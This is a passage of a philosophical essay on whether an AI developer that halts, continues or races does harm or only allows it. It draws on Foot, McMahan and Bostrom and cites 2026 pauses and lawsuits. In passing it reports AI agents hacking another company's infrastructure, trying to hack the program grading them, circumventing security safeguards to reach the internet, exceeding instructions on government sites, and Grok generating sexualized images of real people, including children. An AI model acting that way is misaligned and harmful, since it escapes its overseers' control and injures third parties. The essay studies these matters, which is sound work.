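# When every option open to an AI developer does harm: conflicting moral constraints on halting, continuing and racing

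## What choice does an AI developer face, and why might every option do harm?

Deontological ethics holds that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they would bring about better results. The usual alternative, consequentialism, holds that the right act is whichever has the best results overall. Deontologists have mostly assumed that people can avoid wrongdoing by refraining from acts such as injury and deceit. A company that builds the most capable AI systems may not be able to avoid wrongdoing this way, because some people already depend on its products, it already wrongs others through those products, and its rivals will keep building if it stops.

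We assume that such a company has moral duties of its own, as people ordinarily do when they blame an oil firm for a spill.

*Halting* here means withdrawing the company's deployed systems and stopping frontier training, which is the training of models more capable than those that exist. The objection to halting is that users who depend on the systems will suffer, and some may die, when the service disappears, and that everyone else will lose whatever later systems would have brought, such as new treatments for disease.

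To *continue* is to keep the current systems running without developing more capable ones. A system with many millions of users will wrong some people. It may disclose a patient's records or invent a criminal past for a stranger. A developer that leaves it running knows that more such cases will come.

*Racing* means keeping the current systems running and training more powerful ones as fast as rivals do. It does all the harm that continuing does, and the developer's own next system might also cause a catastrophe.

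Executives describe much the same dilemma. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". Calling a company reckless criticizes what it does to people, whereas saying it deprives them of benefits may only mean that it fails to help them. Deontologists treat these two criticisms very differently.

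### Constraints, rights and the option of refraining

A *constraint* is a moral rule against treating people in a certain way, even when breaking the rule would have better results. For example, a teacher who cannot find out which pupil broke a window may not punish a pupil known to be innocent, even if the punishment would prevent several more broken windows. Most deontologists think that high enough stakes can justify breaking at least some constraints. A constraint's *stringency* is how much must be at stake to justify breaking it. The constraint against killing is more stringent than the constraint against lying.

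Many constraints correspond to *rights*, which are claims that one person holds against another. For example, a patient has a right that their doctor keep their medical record private. The doctor owes this privacy to the patient in particular, so the patient can waive the right, and a doctor who gossips about the record wrongs the patient.

Acting against a right is not always wrong. Philosophers say that any act against a right *infringes* it, but only an unjustified act *violates* it. Someone who takes a neighbor's car without asking, to get a bleeding child to the hospital, infringes the neighbor's right over the car. Someone who takes it for a joyride also violates that right. Even the driver who helped the child owes the neighbor an explanation and a tank of gas, a leftover debt called a *moral remainder*. An AI developer's option may therefore infringe people's rights and still be permissible,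 as long as something justifies it.

The most important distinction here is between doing harm, which means bringing it about, and allowing harm, which means failing to prevent it when one could have. A driver who runs down a cyclist does harm, while a driver who sees a cyclist lying injured and doesn't stop allows it. The cyclist may die either way, but running someone down takes far more to justify than failing to stop. Rushing another injured person to the hospital would be a good reason not to stop, but it wouldn't excuse running a cyclist over.

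This asymmetry normally gives an agent a safe option. The constraints against killing, maiming, stealing and deceiving all forbid actions, and a person can obey any number of them at once by doing none of the things they forbid. Duties to act can conflict, because one lifeguard cannot swim to two people at the same time, but duties to refrain conflict only if refraining from one forbidden thing amounts to doing another. People whom the agent could have saved may still die. But the agent has only allowed those deaths, and on the standard deontological view the duty to prevent harm gives way when the only means of prevention would break a constraint.

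The argument needs an option in which the agent does none of the forbidden things, and for an AI developer that option is hard to identify. Not training the next model seems to be simply refraining, but withdrawing a deployed system requires someone at the company to switch it off, which harms the users who relied on it. If that is more like pulling away a safety net than walking past an accident, halting also breaks a constraint. Leaving the system on is an action too, because the company supplies the computing power and its machines produce every answer, much as a driver who keeps a foot on the accelerator and hits someone has done harm without moving the foot.

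Suppose that halting, continuing and racing all do harm, and that racing also endangers everyone. All three might then be morally forbidden, which philosophers call a *prohibition dilemma*. A skeptic could object that halting only withdraws help the company was free to withdraw, or that the people who misuse a deployed system are responsible for the wrongs that result. It is also disputed whether exposing people to a risk wrongs them if the harm never happens.

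### What the companies did in 2026

In 2026 AI companies had to take public positions on stopping and slowing down development, and some changed theirs within the year.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and so to pause if it could not. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from February 24, dropped that commitment. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose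 their ability to do safety research. Anthropic still published recommendations for the whole industry, but promised to keep in line with them only where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing so too. It also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The February text removed a promise, but Anthropic (2026) clarified in the policy's public change log for April 2 that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit, and that this had also been true under the February version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, keeps the passage on unilateral pauses almost word for word.

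Both versions state the aim of ensuring that, from the standpoint of the world at large, the benefits of the company's models exceed their costs. A consequentialist could accept that aim. A deontologist would also ask who bears the costs, whether the company itself imposes them, and whether those people have a right against the company. The forecast that pausing alone would make the world less safe may be correct, but it would not answer those questions.

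The danger became less hypothetical over the summer, when several OpenAI models in an internal test broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic then disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks, after two incidents of its own. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model had continued to believe it was in a simulation after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Nolan also reported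 that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

In September the heads of the companies joined in. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the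 internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day on a slower pace, according to Martin's September 15 analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the same position, as reported by Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Martin compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting. None wanted to slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage. The US government was not offering that assurance, and President Trump said that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes",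 as quoted by Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

OpenAI nevertheless paused again in late September, announcing the decision hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again, Condon reported. Lotz (2026) later gave a more specific cause in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reporting that OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models after an internal model had circumvented security safeguards to gain unauthorized access to the internet.

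On November 30 Anthropic announced a delay of its own. It had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Anthropic says that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz reported that Anthropic would also try out a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

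*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day and signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also proposes limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

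Outsiders can't easily judge how much the companies gave up by pausing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one batch of models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

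All of these measures stopped or delayed the training of unreleased models. In the terms set out above, a company that took one switched from racing to continuing for a few weeks. No company halted, which would also have meant withdrawing released models from their users. The record therefore contains no evidence about what happens to dependent users when a major system is shut down. It contains little evidence about how rivals respond to a long pause by one company, because the pauses were short and the two leading developers both paused over the summer.

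### The running case

Real developers do not know how much harm each option would do, and arguments about what they should do tend to turn into arguments about forecasts. To keep the moral question separate from the factual one, the table below describes an invented developer with fixed, made-up numbers. In this example, a catastrophe kills 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive.

| | Halt | Continue | Race |
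|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among dependent users | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| People who suffer serious non-lethal rights violations | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk of catastrophe from the developer's own systems | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk of catastrophe from rivals' systems | 10 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | 8 in 1,000 |
| Total risk of catastrophe | 10 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths from catastrophe | 80 million | 80 million | 72 million |

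The last two rows are calculated from the others. The total is the sum of the two risks, assuming for simplicity that at most one catastrophe happens. (If the two were independent, the total under racing would be 1 − 0.999 × 0.992, or 8.992 in 1,000 instead of 9.) Expected deaths are the total multiplied by 8 billion. Here, "violations" means that nothing justifies what happens to the 1,000 people who are wronged, but it leaves open whether the developer is the one who wrongs them.

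Halting and continuing differ only in their near-term effects on identifiable groups of people, with 10 deaths among users on one side and 1,000 lesser wrongs on the other. Continuing and racing differ only in the risk of catastrophe. Racing raises the risk that the developer causes one by 1 in 1,000, or 8 million expected deaths, and lowers the risk that its rivals cause one by 2 in 1,000, or 16 million expected deaths. For a given member of the public, racing instead of continuing reduces the chance of dying in a catastrophe from 10 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000, but increases the chance of dying in one that this developer causes from zero to 1 in 1,000.

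A consequentialist who counts deaths would easily choose racing, which leads to about 8 million fewer deaths than either alternative. The 10 users are too few to affect that result. If each of the 1,000 violations counted as a death, halting would rank slightly ahead of continuing, but racing would still come first by nearly 8 million. So large a difference makes the case a severe test for deontology, because anyone who says the developer may not race has to explain why a constraint should hold despite it.

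The safety case for racing depends mainly on the drop in rivals' risk from 10 to 8 in 1,000. Racing adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, so it lowers the total only if it cuts the rivals' risk by more than that. If the rivals' risk were still 9 in 1,000 or higher, racing would not be justified on grounds of safety. Even by the industry's own account, it is uncertain whether a real developer at the front of the field makes its rivals safer. Amodei argued that a leading company can pull others toward better practices with more force, but admitted that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The essay also denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, so the racing developer in the table does not represent Anthropic.

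The risks in the table total about 1 percent, which is low by the standards of the debate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put Amodei's own estimates of disaster at 15 to 25 percent. Larger figures would raise the stakes, but the structure of the choice would be the same.

The case also leaves out every middle course. A real company might withdraw a system slowly enough for dependent users to find a substitute, fix the faults behind the worst violations, or agree with its rivals to slow down together. If any of these were available with acceptable drawbacks, the developer would not be limited to three harmful options. It would have to look for them before claiming that it had no better choice.

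## Does halting harm people, or only stop helping them?

In the running case, halting leads to 10 expected deaths among dependent users. If halting counts as killing them, it breaks one of the most stringent moral constraints. If it counts only as ceasing to keep them alive, it may still be the morally safe option that deontologists expect an agent to have. Whether halting breaks the constraint therefore depends on how the developer contributes to the deaths, not on how many there are.

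Besides the lost service, people who object to halting cite the delay in later benefits, such as cures, and the advantage that less careful rivals would gain. Rivals would decide for themselves how to use that advantage, which raises separate questions of responsibility. The lost service and the delayed cure need separate treatment because halting takes away a service users already have but delays a cure nobody has yet.

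### What users lost with GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The first time, on August 6–7, 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users, then restored it within days after protests. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o on X between August 6 and 14. About 13 percent described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and about 27 percent described emotional attachment. One user called the loss "a huge blow to business", and others mourned a friend. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a protest are not typical users, so Lai's figures show what kinds of loss people reported but not how common those losses were among ChatGPT users.

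The second withdrawal of GPT-4o lasted. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and acknowledged that losing it would frustrate some of them. Three days before the deadline, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were trying to recreate it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available through the API, which lets outside software call it.

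Other companies' users have reported similar losses. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities devoted to AI companions, found that some people described grief comparable to that of losing a person. Those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure than those whose companion the company had changed or removed.

People who lost GPT-4o could still use its successors in ChatGPT, but a developer that halts withdraws those too. Its users would probably suffer more practical harm than Lai's sample did, though neither study measured deaths.

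### Four ways to be involved in a harm

The modern debate about doing and allowing harm began with a 1967 article by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Foot looked at the agent's relation to the sequence of events that ends in the harm, and distinguished four such relations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out. Imagine a cart that rolls down a hill and injures a man at the bottom:

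- Someone who pushes the cart *initiates* the sequence.
- Someone who gives the cart another push as it slows down *sustains* the sequence.
- Someone who takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart *enables* the harm.
- Someone who could put a rock in the cart's way, but doesn't, *forbears to prevent* the harm.

Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing as allowing it. This distinction is not the same as the one between action and inaction. Removing the rock is an action, yet she counted it as allowing harm. An actor who fails to turn up for a performance does nothing, but still spoils the play.

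Foot based the moral difference on two kinds of rights. *Negative rights*, which are rights against interference, are usually more stringent than *positive rights*, which are rights to help.

Suppose a man with a heart condition uses an AI system to check his prescriptions for dangerous combinations. The developer shuts the system down, he takes two drugs that should not be mixed, and he dies. The sequence that kills him starts with his illness, which leads to the prescriptions, and ends with the drugs' effect on his heart. The developer has removed something that would have interrupted this sequence, so on the usual reading of Foot it has enabled his death, which is a way of allowing it.

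One might object that the man was in no danger while the system was running. Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, raised a similar difficulty with the case of a man who regularly refuels his elderly neighbor's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends, the furnace goes out and the neighbor dies of cold. The helper has plainly allowed the death, yet it seems odd to say that the neighbor was already in danger before the helper left. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, replies that the threat need not exist first. The test is whether the harmful sequence is suitably independent of the agent, as cold weather is independent of the man who refuels the furnace. A hosted AI model, which runs on its developer's computers, resembles the furnace because its users are safe only as long as somebody keeps it running.

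Grief over a lost companion doesn't fit this pattern as well, because the same shutdown may do harm to one user and only allow harm to another. In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Persson and Savulescu (2005) describe a patient whose body adapts so thoroughly to a drug that he will die of shock if the supply stops. They argue that switching off the machine that delivers the drug kills him, because it creates a new cause of death instead of letting the old disease kill him. A user who was content before adopting an AI companion, and who falls into despair when it disappears, resembles that patient. A user who was already depressed, and whom the companion helped to cope, is more like the man with the heart condition. In one post in Lai's sample, a user credits GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. In another, a user calls the withdrawal traumatic because it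 took away a digital friend.

### The net, the respirator and the cancelled donation

Foot's treatment of enabling seems too lenient in some cases. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter places a self-standing net below. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, most people would say the enemy kills the jumper. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, the firefighter seems only to let the jumper die. The same contrast arises with a respirator. An enemy who sneaks into the hospital and switches it off kills the patient, while a doctor who switches it off with official approval seems to let the patient die.

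McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, used such cases to argue that some removals do harm and others only allow it. In another of his cases, an accountant is about to give away 10 percent of a client's income, through a misunderstanding, to save lives in a poor village. The client phones to stop the payment, which is an action but seems no different from never having offered the money.

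Under McMahan's test, removing aid counts as allowing harm only if the remover provided the aid and it either needs more from the provider or has not yet begun to work. Someone acting on the provider's behalf counts as the provider. The table applies the test to these cases and to two ways of withdrawing an AI system.

| Removal | Did the remover provide the aid? | Does it need more from the provider? | Was it already working? | Result |
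|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy takes the firefighter's net | No | No | No | Doing |
| Firefighter moves the net | Yes | No | No | Allowing |
| Enemy switches off the respirator | No | Yes | Yes | Doing |
| Doctor switches off the respirator for the hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowing |
| Donor cancels the payment | Yes | Yes | No | Allowing |
| Developer shuts down a hosted model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowing |
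| Developer remotely disables copies on users' own machines | Yes | No | Yes | Doing |

A hosted model needs electricity, computing power and staff for as long as it runs. McMahan discusses this sort of aid, life support that "draws continuously on the provider's resources", in a passage that Persson and Savulescu quote. OpenAI gave a similar reason for retiring GPT-4o, saying that retiring models let it focus on improving the ones most people use. A copy that runs on a user's own computer needs nothing further from the developer, so disabling it would be more like taking back a net after it had caught someone.

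Persson and Savulescu object that McMahan's test covertly relies on moral judgment. McMahan counts aid as continuing even when nobody has to do anything to maintain it, if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider. But saying that resources properly belong to someone largely means that they may withdraw them. If that is why withdrawing them is called "letting die", the label cannot explain why withdrawing them is permissible.

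They prefer a test without moral terms. Roughly, an agent lets something happen if it would have happened even if the agent had made no decision. By that standard, a doctor who removes a feeding tube causes the patient's death, while a doctor who doesn't replace an empty bag of nutrition lets the patient die.

Two developers could halt on the same day, after the same notice, one by switching off its servers and the other by letting its data-center contract lapse. On Persson and Savulescu's test, the first causes its users' deaths and the second allows them. Persson and Savulescu can accept this because they deny that the difference matters morally. Someone who thinks it does matter would have to say that a developer can escape a constraint against killing by waiting for its contract to run out. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the distinction deontologists need is not simply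 between acting and not acting.

### Can one label cover every removal?

Quinn and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett both counted removing a barrier to harm as doing harm. For Quinn, an agent does harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, and switching off a server is an action. Bennett's version of doing harm is being "positively relevant" to it, which means that most of the ways the agent could have behaved at the time would not have led to the harm. Most things a company's staff could do at any given moment would leave the servers on, so switching them off counts as doing on his account too.

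Both accounts have the same trouble with the lapsed contract. Not renewing it is an inaction, and most things the staff could do that day would leave it unrenewed. This would not have troubled Bennett, who concluded that the distinction had no moral weight in itself. Quinn gave it moral weight and suggested that his account might need amending for withdrawals of aid but, as Woollard notes, never explained how.

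Samuel Rickless takes the opposite view, that removing a barrier to harm counts as allowing the harm. He argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment about the net. If a passerby instead moves the net away from one jumper to save five, the act no longer looks like killing. On this view, a developer that halts allows its users' deaths, provided they die of a threat that the service was holding back. Rickless makes an exception for an executioner who opens a gallows trapdoor, because nothing threatened the prisoner until it opened. The contented user who falls into despair might be an exception for the same reason.

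Woollard answers with two cases in which a man takes a net from under a jumper because he needs it to save his wife. Woollard thinks that he merely allows the jumper's death if the net is his own, but does harm if it is the jumper's. Since his motive is the same in both cases, this is good evidence that malice cannot be the whole explanation. Woollard admits, though, that many people would call it murder if the man took his own net away just to protect its expensive frame from heat damage. The reason for a withdrawal therefore affects how people describe it, even when the man owns the net.

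Several philosophers have instead proposed a third category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved, and regards it as morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources, and argues that its moral status depends largely on who has a right to them. On both views, the moral status of halting an AI service depends on who is entitled to it.

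Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the third category enabling and, unlike Foot, do not treat it as a form of allowing. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard 2019) examines their account, in which an agent enables harm when their action is relevant to it but no complete causal process connects the action to the victim. Whoever removes the rock does something relevant to the man's injury, but the process that injures him runs through the cart, not through that person. Barry and Øverland think that people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. A developer that halts would then need a stronger reason than one that never offered a service, but a weaker one than if it had poisoned its users.

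Three studies in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, found some evidence that people treat enabling harm as a third category, distinct from both doing and allowing it. When asked who should compensate the victim, participants treated an enabler more like a doer if the enabler was at fault, and more like an allower if the enabler was innocent. If people judge AI companies the same way, they would hold a developer that carelessly cut off its users to a higher standard than one that stopped for good reason. But the experiments only show how people use these concepts, and most people could be wrong about what an enabler owes.

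### Dependence and promises

The strongest reason for saying that a halt only allows harm is that users lose nothing except the developer's own help. Frances Kamm similarly argues that letting someone die can be more acceptable than killing them, partly because the victim loses only life that they would have had through the agent's help. But a user who gave up other help to rely on an AI system may lose more than the developer's help.

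Suppose that 6 of the 10 users in the running case would have died earlier without the service. The other 4 stopped attending a clinic to use the AI system and can't go back because the clinic has closed. If the developer halts, the 6 lose time that the developer gave them. The 4 end up worse off than if the developer had never offered them anything, so Kamm's reason for leniency does not apply to them.

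It doesn't follow that the developer kills the 4 by halting. According to Persson and Savulescu, McMahan considers someone who infects a patient, keeps the patient alive, and later disconnects the life support. McMahan says this person may have killed the patient by infecting them, but that disconnecting the life support is still letting the patient die. Likewise, a developer that lured people away from clinics might have wronged them when it lured them. What it owes them as a result is a question about its past conduct.

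Promises affect the classification more directly, because they can change who is entitled to the aid. Woollard describes a driver who moves a car out of the path of a boulder, which then crushes Victor. If the car was Victor's, Woollard thinks the driver does harm, even though the driver only removed a barrier. A hospital that has paid for a year of an AI service has a similar claim to that service, at least until the year ends, but a free user whom the company promised nothing does not.

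A user whom a company encouraged to rely on its product, without promising that it would last, falls between these two cases. Lai argues that platforms which deliberately cultivate companion-like personas cannot treat retiring a model "as a purely technical swap", and suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry part of the relationship over to a new one. These are reasonable demands about how a company should withdraw a model, but they don't imply that it must provide the service forever.

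For most users of a hosted model, a halt is closer to allowing harm than to doing it. The exceptions are people who have a claim to continued service and people whom the withdrawal itself injures. Quinn and Bennett would disagree about the classification, but their accounts awkwardly imply that a lapsed contract would change it. If some of the 10 users are exceptions, halting does not wholly avoid doing harm.

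### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the lives lost through delay. He considers only people alive today and assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure disease and reverse aging. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

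The simplest model allows a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 more years to live. If the launch succeeds, people keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and can expect about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

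which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would put the limit at about 33 percent.

Most real proposals are to wait, not to give up superintelligence forever, so Bostrom also asks how long a delay would be worthwhile if safety research kept reducing the risk. Let *p* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which is 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate afterwards, which is 1/1,400. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

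*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105. A starting risk of 5 percent then calls for launching immediately, 20 percent for waiting about eight months, and 50 percent for waiting a little over nine years. Waiting is worthwhile only while each year of research saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away.

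Valuing later years less than earlier ones usually lengthens the best delay in Bostrom's basic model, while expecting a better quality of life after launch shortens it. Old and sick people generally gain from an earlier launch, since they may not live to see a later one. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to develop such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The paper doesn't recommend a policy, and it lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as work moving to less scrupulous developers.

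The model spreads deaths evenly over time, which makes short delays look worse than they are. Its yearly death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but only about 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive now will die decades from now, so the model overstates the immediate loss of life from waiting roughly threefold.

Other critics reject the approach more fundamentally. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. A developer that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, whereas a heart patient decides about surgery only for themselves. Bostrom's calculations address what would be best for people on average, but not whether anyone may impose the gamble on them.

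Even so, the number of possible deaths is too large to ignore. If one developer's halt delayed the end of disease and aging by a month, about 5 million people might die who would otherwise have lived. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. The delay might also be much shorter than a month if the developer's rivals kept going. But even one percent of 5 million is 50,000 people, compared with 10 dependent users.

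### Is a forgone cure a harm?

On Foot's account, a developer that stops its research forbears to prevent these deaths. The diseases started without it, and it removes no barrier to them, because the cure doesn't exist yet. The same is true of a chemist who retires a year before she would have discovered a drug. Patients who die during that year have suffered a terrible loss, but she has not harmed them, and it would be strange to put her in the same category as a manufacturer whose chemicals gave them cancer.

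The developer acts when it cancels its training runs, but that makes no difference here. The donor also acts when phoning the accountant, and McMahan's test gives the same result for both because the aid is the agent's own and has not yet begun to work. The future patients also have a weaker case than the dependent users, since the developer has not promised them the cure and they have not given up anything in reliance on it.

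A developer that stops its own work doesn't prevent anyone else from looking for a cure. This makes halting different from cases where blocking help clearly harms someone. If a gunman stops a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, the gunman has harmed the patient, because he interfered with help that someone else was giving. A developer would be more like the gunman if it sabotaged another laboratory or destroyed a finished drug that belonged to someone else.

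The objection that slowing AI delays cures is much stronger against a government ban than against a developer that halts alone. The developer withholds only its own efforts, whereas a ban on the research prevents willing developers from helping willing patients, so the government can't defend it by saying that it merely declined to help.

A ban on AI research might be defensible even if it blocks a cure. Kamm imagines someone driving five people to a hospital for an antivenom they need to survive. The driver can get there in time only by running over a person in the road, and may not do that, even though all five will die. A police officer who stopped the car would block a cure but also prevent a killing. Whether a ban on AI research is like stopping that car depends on whether the developer's work would wrong anyone.

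## Who does the harm when a deployed system violates someone's rights?

In the running case, 1,000 people have their rights seriously violated if the developer leaves its systems on. Continuing breaks a constraint 1,000 times if the developer itself commits those violations. But if users commit them and the developer only fails to prevent them, continuing may be the same kind of act as halting, which mostly allows harm to users who depend on the systems. The answer depends on how much the system contributes to the violations and whether the developer still controls it.

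### Two kinds of case

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person, sometimes a child, with a short instruction and get back a picture of that person undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample. In June, months after xAI had pledged to act, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting sexualized fakes of famous women.

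It is well documented that Grok altered pictures of real people in this way, but who should answer for it is disputed. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI, alleging that Grok generated sexualized images and an abusive video of her without her consent. She wants the company to delete the images and prevent Grok from making more, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). xAI has also sued one of its users, a man in South Carolina, for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI holds the user responsible in that case, while plaintiffs in other lawsuits hold xAI responsible.

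The person allegedly harmed by a system can also be its user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him, helped him plan, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor raised an alarm after he described an earlier attempt. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied causing the death, blamed misuse of the product, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had already acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but that general acknowledgment doesn't establish what caused Raine's death.

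The Raines' complaint accuses the system of encouraging someone to die, which is doing something to them, and of not raising an alarm, which is failing to help. If only the second accusation were true, the system would have allowed a harm that began elsewhere.

### What a user's request changes

Woollard holds that an agent does harm when an unbroken chain of *substantial* facts connects their behavior to it. These are mostly positive facts, such as a boulder's rolling down a hill. If Bob pushes a boulder onto Victor, every link in the chain is a positive fact. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob doesn't drive his car into its path, he is connected to Victor's death only by the fact that his car was not there. That is a negative fact about Bob's own property, so he merely allows the death.

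With Grok, an unbroken chain of positive facts connects the company to the victim. The company runs its servers, the model produces the picture, and the picture appears on X. But the chain includes a user's request. A chain of positive facts also connects a paint shop to the walls its customers deface, and it would be odd to say that the shop vandalizes them.

An art shop sells materials, and the customer does the painting. A forger who takes commissions also acts at a customer's request, but he makes the forgery himself. A system that turns a photograph and one sentence into a fake nude is much closer to the forger than to the shop. The user who asked for the picture also did wrong, but that doesn't excuse the company, so Asato could be right to sue xAI even if xAI is right to sue its customer.

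Other misuse is more like the paint shop. A fraudster asks the system for a polite letter about an unpaid invoice and sends it to a pensioner who owes nothing. The letter would have been harmless if the pensioner had owed the money, and it was the fraudster who lied about the debt. The developer might have a duty to watch for such schemes, but it has not defrauded the pensioner.

The comparison with a forger is weakened by the fact that a forger understands the commission and decides to accept it, whereas it may be that no one at the company saw the user's request. The developer does the harm only if its machine's actions count as its own.

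### Quinn's train

Quinn described a case in which a person does harm through a machine without taking any action. You are on a train to rescue five people from imminent death when you see a man trapped on the track ahead. You could pull a cord to stop the train, but freeing him would take too long for you to save the five. You don't pull the cord, and the train crushes him.

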